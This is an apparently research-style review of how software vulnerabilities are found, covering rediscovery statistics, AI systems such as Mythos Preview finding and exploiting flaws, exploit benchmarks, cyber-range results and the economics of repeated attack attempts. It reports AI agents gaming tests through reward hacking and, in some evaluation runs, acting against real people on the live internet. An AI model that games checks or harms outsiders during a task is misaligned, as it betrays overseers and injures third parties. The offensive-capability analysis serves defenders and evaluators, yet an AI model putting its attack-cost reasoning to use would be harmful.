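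If searching used up a program's flaws, discoveries in any given version should slow as it ages. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a public database, examining four operating systems closely, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear decline in any of them. He also grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities by when they first appeared in a released program. Among those from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data exaggerates any decline, because the study ended before flaws could be found late in the life of newer programs. Even so, the pooled data suggested that half the flaws would survive for years. Rescorla gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve implies about 2.8.

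These results are weaker than they may sound. The quarterly counts were small and erratic, so a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected. Rescorla concluded only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. He also had no measure of how hard people were searching, and he called for better data.

Andy Ozment tried to answer this question using OpenBSD. Its public archive records every change to the code, so he could trace each flaw to the date it was introduced. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), he analyzed 39 flaws found in version 2.2 over 30 months. Two statistical models fitted the data, with estimated totals of about 43 and 50 flaws, which would have left between four and eleven still to find.

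A longer study a year later, *Milk or Wine*, found that flaws ran out more slowly. Ozment and Schechter followed the next version, 2.3, for seven and a half years and counted 87 flaws that were already in the code at its release. The two studies drew on different sources, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but the first estimate was evidently far too low. It was based on a period when discoveries had begun to slow, which led the models to predict that few flaws were left.

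Still, the longer study found that reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. In the best-fitting model, the average gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found roughly two thirds of the original flaws by the end. The search was slow, since half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Old code also stayed important because at least 61% of the lines in the final version were unchanged from the first.

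Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, so other software may improve more slowly. Like Rescorla, they could not measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so reports may have fallen because fewer flaws remained or because fewer people were looking.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. But the number per million lines of newly added code kept fluctuating, and the researchers conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

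Part of the apparent improvement comes from the method. A study like this can count only flaws that people have found, so the newest releases always look safer than they are. The effect can be large because flaws often stay hidden for years. In OpenBSD, a quarter of the vulnerabilities lasted more than three years, and a tenth lasted more than seven.

Together, the OpenBSD studies make it unlikely that flaws are found at a constant rate, at least in old code in a carefully maintained system. They don't show that anyone has found nearly all the flaws.

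### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery, when separate searchers find the same flaw, gives another way to estimate how many flaws exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing a first catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two people searched a program independently, each found 100 flaws, and ten were the same. The program would have about 100 × 100 ÷ 10, or 1,000 flaws. Rescorla's argument relies on the same principle, that a small overlap suggests a large number of flaws.

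Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. Of 182 vulnerabilities for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least two people had independently reported 14, or 7.7%. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft did not always credit everyone and a second finder counted only if they reported the flaw before the fix came out, usually within about three months. Ozment rejected the idea that rediscovery is too rare to matter based on this figure.

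In 2017, the American research institute RAND studied flaws that a private group had kept secret. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that the flaws had an average life of 6.9 years and that the chance of somebody else finding a given flaw was 5.7% per year. The chance depends heavily on the period measured. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, it was under 1% in the first ninety days, but 40% of the flaws became public over the whole life of the collection. The lifetime figure is consistent with the yearly one, since at a steady 5.7% a year, 40% would be public after about nine years.

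A Harvard study the same year found higher rediscovery rates in widely used software. Its first version covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year, according to Naked Security. The revised version, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), lowered the overall figure to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both products, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

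The two studies covered different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from specialists who had reason to keep them secret, and probably included many that were hard to find. The Harvard data came from popular products that many people search at once, often for rewards. The clustering in the first month also suggests that something prompts several people to look in the same place. Ozment lists possible causes, including shared tools and the discovery of a new class of flaw. Between August and October 2004, for instance, people published 22 vulnerabilities in software libraries that process images.

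Shared habits like these make the overlap a poor guide to the total. If two people use the same tool, they will find many of the same flaws even in a program that contains thousands of others. The formula then underestimates the total, as it also does when some flaws are much easier to find than the rest. At best, it can estimate how many flaws the people searching could find. Android's high rate therefore doesn't show that Android was nearly free of flaws.

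At the measured rediscovery rate of 12.7%, Rescorla's inequality implies that publishing a flaw reduces the damage from attacks only if secret attacks would do about seven times as much damage as public ones. At RAND's lifetime figure of 40%, the factor is 1.5. Both calculations assume that every rediscoverer is an attacker, as Rescorla did to give disclosure its best chance. They also treat the damage from public attacks as fixed, although it falls when users install fixes quickly. The case for finding flaws therefore depends less on using up the supply than Rescorla's critics might have hoped, and more on how soon fixes reach users.

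### What changes with a new kind of searcher

Each of these studies measured the flaws that searchers could find at the time. OpenBSD is a good test of what a different searcher can find, because people had been auditing it for so long. Shi and colleagues' count averages about 12 recorded vulnerabilities a year. The thousand agent runs by Anthropic's researchers in 2026 produced several dozen findings. Some may be too minor to qualify as vulnerabilities, and some may be in code added since 2020. Even so, this many findings would be unlikely if two decades of searching had nearly used up the flaws.

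Firefox had an even larger group of people looking for its flaws, and Mozilla pays for reports. Shi and colleagues' figures average about 180 vulnerabilities a year. Anthropic has since reported 112 genuine flaws to Mozilla. These were memory errors, which fuzzers can also detect, so they had not gone unfound simply because earlier tools couldn't recognize them.

In the species model, the agent's chances of finding each flaw differ from those of the fuzzers and people who searched before it, so it may still find many flaws in a program they had nearly exhausted. Flaws that a fuzzer would very rarely find may be common finds for a searcher that can read the code. The count of known flaws then starts climbing again, as it did when OSS-Fuzz took on image software that others had already searched.

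These results come from early searches with a new tool, when finds should be most plentiful, so they can't show how long the supply of flaws will last. To find out, researchers would need to run the same model repeatedly on the same version of a program and count the new, confirmed flaws found with each doubling of spending. If that count shrinks each time, as in Lohn and Jackson's model of fuzzing, the model being tested will soon run out of flaws to find, but if it holds steady or grows, the search could go on for years. A total such as "several dozen flaws in a thousand runs" could come from either kind of search, because it doesn't show how many of the flaws were new in the last few hundred runs.

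The audits by Shafique, Miller and Heymann come closer, on a much smaller scale. Their agents were still finding a copy of one mistake three rounds after first fixing it, so a first pass does not find everything an agent can find. But the agents fixed the code between rounds, and the programs were small, so the audits are weak evidence of how quickly finds would decline in a program the size of a browser.

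If many people run the same few models on the same code, they will tend to find the same flaws, so rediscovery should become more common. That would strengthen the case for finding and fixing flaws early, because an attacker with the same model would be more likely to find any that a defender left in place. Maintainers would also have more duplicate reports to sort through. But a model's results vary from run to run, so two people using the same model will not find exactly the same flaws, just as an attacker could still find a bug that Google's fuzzers had missed.

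New code keeps the yield from searching above zero. If a defender removes every flaw that a given model can find in a program, later runs with that model will find flaws only as fast as developers add them, and Shi and colleagues found no steady improvement in the safety of new code. For a program under active development, the yield would then settle at a low level, as it has for the fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz, and rise again whenever a better search tool became available.

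## What have AI systems found in real software, and at what cost?

AI systems began finding unknown flaws in widely used software in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits Big Sleep, an early example from Google, with finding a critical memory-safety flaw in a popular database engine. In August 2024, automatic systems in the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found a real bug in the database program SQLite3, along with 22 flaws that the organizers had planted (DARPA, 2024).

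A few finds show that a method can work, but not how often it works or how many attempts it takes. The contest's 2025 final and Anthropic's 2026 searches provide better evidence on both.

### Guessing at a fault and testing the guess

An AI agent usually starts by reading part of the program's code rather than trying random inputs. It guesses at a fault, such as a length that the program never checks, and works out what input would expose it. Then it runs the program on that input. If nothing goes wrong, the agent revises the guess or drops it. Many guesses are wrong, but each test targets a particular fault.

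*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment in the code, a memory buffer should be reused if it was large enough, but the line below tested for the reverse. A reader can see the mistake by comparing the two, but a fuzzer would have needed a harness that tried buffers of several sizes while also controlling the data that arrived over the network. The flaw reached users in September 2023 and remained until March 2026.

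Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a subtler flaw in FFmpeg without human help. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice here". If a frame has enough slices, a real slice gets the reserved number, and the program writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, which probably explains why fuzzers missed the flaw for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

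### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws a search of real software has missed, but the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge knew about most of the flaws in their contest because they had planted them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest's records and the finalists' code. For about 143 hours in 2025, seven fully automatic systems searched modified versions of 24 open-source programs, including Wireshark and curl (a tool for transferring data over the internet). The organizers had written most of the 63 planted flaws by hand so that language models could not reproduce memorized answers. A system scored for finding a flaw only if it submitted an input that made the program fail.

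DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and fixed 43. DARPA initially reported 70 planted flaws, which made the share 77%. Bengio and colleagues attribute that 77% to a single AI system, but it was the combined result of all seven. The security company Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, reports that its system found 28 flaws.

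Ordinary fuzzing could have found many of the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues later ran a standard fuzzer on the contest programs, up to three times for up to six hours, using only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The AI systems found 22 of the remaining 29, which the researchers credit mainly to the language models. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

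Fifteen of the 22 flaws that only the AI systems found were in recent code changes that the organizers had asked them to review, which narrowed their search. Some of the 22 needed input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with a form inside it. Others could be reached only after the program had decompressed or decoded its input. A random change to compressed data usually corrupts it, whereas a system that has read the code can prepare the data needed to trigger the flaw and then compress it.

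The contest is an imperfect measure of ability. The organizers made many of the flaws in the C code easy to find because they wanted to test repairs. But the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, and some systems missed easy flaws because they ran out of disk space or used the wrong memory checker. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

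The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. After the final, DARPA offered the teams bonus prizes for searching other important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Team Atlanta, which won, ran several independent search systems side by side and writes that this works only when an automatic check can judge the results. A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but a program that stops crashing has not necessarily been repaired. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write fixes for the planted flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's fixes that had passed every automatic test, and 46% of the other's. Some fixes stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

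### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues report that in several weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands more that appeared to be of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The team searched mostly open-source code, but the model could also reconstruct approximate source code for programs whose makers do not publish it.

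The most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD was 27 years old and let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, and built a working exploit for it, with no human help after the first request. That flaw gave an outsider full control of some servers.

Anthropic checked the results in stages. For memory-safety flaws, it used a memory checker to confirm that the program had misused its memory. Anthropic then used another run of the model to assess whether each flaw was real and important, and human specialists reviewed the most serious reports before they were sent out. In 198 reports, the specialists gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time.

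The estimate of thousands of serious flaws assumes that the unreviewed reports are as good as these 198, but they may be worse because the most serious reports went to the specialists first. Carlini and colleagues give the rate of agreement on severity, which is not quite the same as the share of reports that were real. Outsiders could check very little of this in April because almost none of the flaws had a fix yet and Anthropic was keeping the details secret. Anthropic did publish digital fingerprints of some reports, which will let readers confirm later that the reports existed at the time, but not that the flaws were real.

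Building an exploit can also help check a flaw. The team would have expected, from reading the FreeBSD code, that a standard protection would block any attack. Only the working exploit showed that the protection did not cover that part of the program. But the model often failed to build a working exploit. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it had not exploited any of them remotely after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary account on the machine.

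### What the published costs cover

Published costs range from tens of dollars to tens of thousands, mostly because they measure different things.

| Published cost | What it paid for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $152 | One successful task in the AI Cyber Challenge final | All seven teams' computing, divided by every success of any kind |
| Under $50 | The most serious OpenBSD flaw | The one run that found it |
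| Under $20,000 | That flaw and several dozen other OpenBSD findings | About a thousand runs |
| About $10,000 | Several important FFmpeg flaws | Several hundred runs |
| Under $2,000 | One Linux exploit, built from flaws that were already public | One successful exploit |

The $152 is the cost per successful task, not per flaw. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a fix, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these together. Several teams could also succeed with the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Divided by the 72 distinct flaws DARPA counted, 54 planted and 18 real, the total comes to about $5,000 per flaw. This is too high for finding alone, because the money also paid for fixes and verdicts, but it is a better figure than the $152 to compare with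 a bug bounty, which normally pays once for each new flaw. DARPA used the $152 for that comparison. Neither figure includes the two years that teams spent building their systems.

The $50 figure for OpenBSD excludes all the other runs. The $20,000 total includes them, but it covers only a search that Carlini and colleagues chose to write about. They don't give the overall cost of the several weeks of searching, which would include any programs where the model found little, so the average cost per find could be higher.

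The $2,000 for a Linux exploit also needs adjusting for failed attempts. The team gave the model 100 known flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on them succeeded. If the failures cost about as much as the published success, each working exploit cost less than $4,000 on average. Writing such an exploit has traditionally taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

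None of Anthropic's figures clearly includes the specialists who checked the reports. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, separate the stages that a search has to pay for before a maintainer accepts the result. In simplified form:

cost per accepted flaw = (model runs + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

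Suppose a $20,000 search produces 50 reports, of which 40 are real. (These numbers are invented, apart from the $20,000.) If a specialist earning $150 an hour spends three hours on each report, checking adds $22,500, and each confirmed flaw costs about $1,060. If each real flaw then takes another ten hours to fix and review at the same rate, the cost per flaw rises to about $2,560. Running the model would account for about a fifth of that.

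### Benchmarks for building exploits

Benchmarks give every model the same flaws, which makes comparison easier. Three recent ones use real flaws that developers have already fixed.

| Benchmark | Known flaws | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 in many programs | Crashing the old version but not the fixed one | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench | 41 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome | Running the attacker's own code, with V8's defenses on | 0 | 21 |
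| ExploitGym | 898 in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | Running the attacker's own code within two hours, with some defenses off | 15 | 157 |

All three give the model information about the flaw in advance, so they measure how well it can exploit a flaw rather than find one. Some of the flaws may also have appeared in a model's training data.

The CyberGym scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Opus 4.6 later scored 74%, which halves the gap. The benchmark has little room left to separate strong models. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and leading models can crash the program in over 95% of tasks if crashes from any flaw count, not just the one described.

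*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the two harder benchmarks. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 steps on the way to full control, and a program checks each one. Each model made six tries at each flaw, three of them with extra reminders about its time limit, and the 21 successes combine all six tries. No other model reached full control in the same setup, though one did so for two flaws with its own specialized software.

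In ExploitGym, a model must retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running its own code, and another model judges whether it used the intended flaw. Including successes through other flaws, Mythos Preview retrieved the string 226 times and Opus 4.6 did so 36 times. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws can give an attacker this kind of control, so the 157 successes are roughly a quarter of what is possible.

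Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was only modestly better at these skills. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an entire simulated attack, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Better at finding flaws, or only at exploiting them?

Two months after Anthropic's announcement, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

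Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Large firms with early access reported many more vulnerabilities, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with that much money. Pesoli and colleagues' figures for Firefox are hard to interpret for the same reason. Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws found by Opus 4.6 as high severity, and 180 of those found by Mythos Preview. The 14 came from two weeks of searching, but without knowing how much effort went into finding the 180, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

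Curl provides some evidence against a large jump. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic publicized. This is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in a whole program.

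One of Anthropic's own tests gives a fairer comparison, because every model got the same number of runs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded its worst crash in each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the second. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels, two to four times as many, depending on whether the first count for Opus 4.6 includes the second. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

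That suggests a gain in finding flaws and a much larger gain in exploiting them. The gain per dollar could be smaller if each run of Mythos Preview costs more. Several crashes may also come from the same flaw.

In later work consistent with these results, Bajaj and colleagues used an older model, Opus 4.6, to search the Linux kernel, partly by having it direct a fuzzer towards groups of related functions. They found about 200 distinct crashes. By the time they published, more than 20 of the bugs had CVE numbers and others were still going through disclosure. One flaw had gone undetected through over four years of continuous fuzzing because it appeared only when two operations overlapped with precise timing, and a fuzzer guided by coverage can't detect that it has come close to that timing.

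When the group tried to exploit that flaw, the agent failed for two days, until a human expert found a way past one of the kernel's defenses. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux exploits by combining two or more flaws. This is not a controlled comparison, because the flaws were different. Still, a model that people could already buy was finding many flaws in some of the world's most thoroughly tested code.

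Mythos Preview may still have made searching cheaper, even if it finds no more flaws than its predecessor. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, partly because it can often prove a flaw is real by exploiting it. That would cut the cost of checking the flaws it reports.

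## What do capture-the-flag exercises show about repeated attempts?

People who search real software for flaws seldom publish every failed attempt, and they cannot know which flaws they missed. Capture-the-flag exercises avoid both problems because an attempt succeeds only if it finds a hidden string. Researchers can reset the exercise, run the same model again and total the cost. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most security uses of agents are in work with this kind of immediate, verifiable feedback. The exercises therefore test agents on the work that suits them best, and agents may do worse on flaws that are harder to check.

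### What models have solved, and when

Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, took 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Agents at the time could not finish many of them, and a pass-or-fail score would have shown little, so Cybench split tasks into smaller steps. By July 2026, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin had said that the firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

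The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses private exercises, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers. It sorts the exercises by how much experience a person would need to complete them. In early 2024, the best models could barely complete the beginner exercises, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert exercises.

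AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI has since reported results for two harder ranges.

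| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

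The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which used a newer version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen only the early version's results. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

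Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it. GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the public version's safeguards.

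AI models have improved less at some kinds of exercise than at others. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in every attempt at its narrow exercises in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already averaged 94% and 85% respectively. In evasion, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, only one percentage point more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

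Cooling Tower simulates a company with industrial equipment, and no model completed it until a month after one had completed The Last Ones. This delay is weak evidence of how hard industrial equipment is to attack, because the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

### The chance of at least one success

As with a fuzzer's random inputs, if each attempt has a chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

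1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is 2%, someone who tests the model only once or twice will probably conclude that it can't do the task, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. AISI's longer runs cost about $10 each on average, so a hundred attempts would cost about $1,000. A searcher who stopped at the first success would need 50 attempts on average, or about $500.

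The formula is misleading when *p* is an average over many tasks, such as a benchmark score. The table shows three invented sets of 100 exercises. In each set, a model that tries every exercise once solves two on average.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved after 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on all 100 exercises | 2 | 18 | 87 |
| 20% on 10 exercises, zero on 90 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
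| 50% on 4 exercises, zero on 96 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The right method is to apply the formula to each exercise separately and add up the results, as Böhme and Falk did for bugs of different rarity. The total is never higher than the one obtained by applying the formula to the average score, and it can be far lower. Repeated attempts help only with exercises the model has some chance of solving.

Mythos Preview's 73% is hard to interpret for this reason. AISI uses a set of 70 exercises for comparisons over time, and only eight of them are at expert level. A model that always solved six of those eight and never solved the other two would score 75%, and so would a model that solved each of the eight three times out of four. More attempts would not help the first model, but would soon bring the second to 100%.

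Irregular reports that on CyScenarioBench, the benchmark of entire simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It also solved 20 of the 22 narrow exercises at least once. The two unsolved exercises must both be in evasion, since it never failed in the other two categories.

However, a few failures do not show that a model cannot solve a task. A model with a one-in-ten chance per attempt will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave each model five attempts at each of AISI's exercises. They counted an exercise as within reach if the model solved it at least twice, which excludes most lucky wins. Newer models had more exercises within reach, especially hard ones, and solved those exercises more reliably.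 Much of the recent progress therefore came from raising the chance of success per attempt on tasks where it had been close to zero, which rerunning an older model would not have achieved.

A cheaper model saves money only on exercises it can solve at least some of the time. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared downloadable models with the leading closed ones. On exercises that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the cheaper model is the obvious choice for flaws of that difficulty. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average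 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, and the extra attempts would not help if they all stalled at the same step.

That protection may not last long. AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Repetition also makes rare side effects more likely. AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organizations on the live internet.

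### Longer attempts or more attempts

The chance of success also depends on how long each attempt may last. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Working with Irregular, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, and *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about five percentage points per doubling. Using more machines had a similar effect in Böhme and Falk's fuzzing tests.

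About 8% of the capture-the-flag exercises were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on these exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores underestimate what they could do with a higher limit.

But raising the token limit on each attempt makes the search more efficient only up to a point. In AISI and Irregular's tests, the number of tokens used per success starts high, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and falls as the limit rises. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is working on something it cannot solve. A searcher who knew the most efficient limit would do better to stop each attempt there and start again.

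For long tasks, the most efficient attempt length can be very long. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. None of the models AISI had tested by mid-2026 could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens, each starting from scratch, would therefore all have failed to complete it, while one attempt of 100 million gave the early Mythos Preview about a 30% chance of success.

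McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off directly, though not on hacking exercises. They compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on medical questions from 50% to 78%. TerminalBench is probably closer to hacking, since its tasks involve many steps at a computer's command line. Splitting raised the success rate there only from 66% to 72%, and only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one.

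These comparisons also depend on recognizing the one success among the ten. In AISI's exercises, the agent learns when it has succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this information helps on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Letting a model answer repeatedly within one attempt raised its score by 25 points if it was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points if it wasn't. On TerminalBench, the feedback made no clear difference to the final success rate, perhaps because the models could run their own tests. Repeated attempts probably help less when the searcher has no such test, as with many logic flaws.

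### Known flaws, small targets and no defenders

A capture-the-flag exercise always contains a flaw to find, so it always makes sense to keep trying. In real software, a hundred failures may mean that the flaw is hard to find or that there isn't one. Irregular's FrontierCyber removes this advantage by testing models on current software and devices with no planted flaw, where they must reach a stated goal such as running their own code. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database program. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

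Most exercises also give the agent an advantage by pointing it at a single small target. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and left agents to find the services and work out what was wrong with each. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, submitted 13 strings, and 11 were correct. The other five models found between five and eight.

Poor choices of target probably don't explain these low scores, because four of the six models got through all 40 services within their budgets. Rani and colleagues' system queued every service it found and sent a team of agents to each, so the agents had few choices to make. They seem to have failed mostly at recognizing or exploiting the flaws. The study did not give the same agents the same 40 services one at a time, so we can't tell how much harder the crowded setting made the task. The models date from 2025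 or early 2026, and Rani and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work.

The lack of defenders matters most for calculating how much repeated attempts help. AISI's ranges had no security staff watching, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now probably need active defenders, although defenders make a test much more complex and expensive and make its result depend on their skill.

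Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and that each failure has a chance *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If *d* is 5% (an invented figure), this comes to about 29%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Without defenders, a hundred attempts would give 87%.

This limit applies to attacks on a live network. If anyone can download the software, an attacker can look for flaws in it on their own machine, fail thousands of times without alerting anybody, and approach a real target only once they have a working exploit.

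## What weaknesses do agents run into during ordinary work?

An agent can find weaknesses without being asked to look for them. Someone who gives an agent a job usually also gives it a way to tell when the job is done, such as tests that its code must pass. The agent tries one approach, checks the result and tries another if the first fails. But the tests check only part of what the person wanted, so some approaches pass them without doing the job. An agent that keeps going after the legitimate approaches have failed is in effect searching for a flaw, using the tests to check whether each attempt works.

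*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Many researchers call it cheating, though an agent can do it without trying to deceive anyone.

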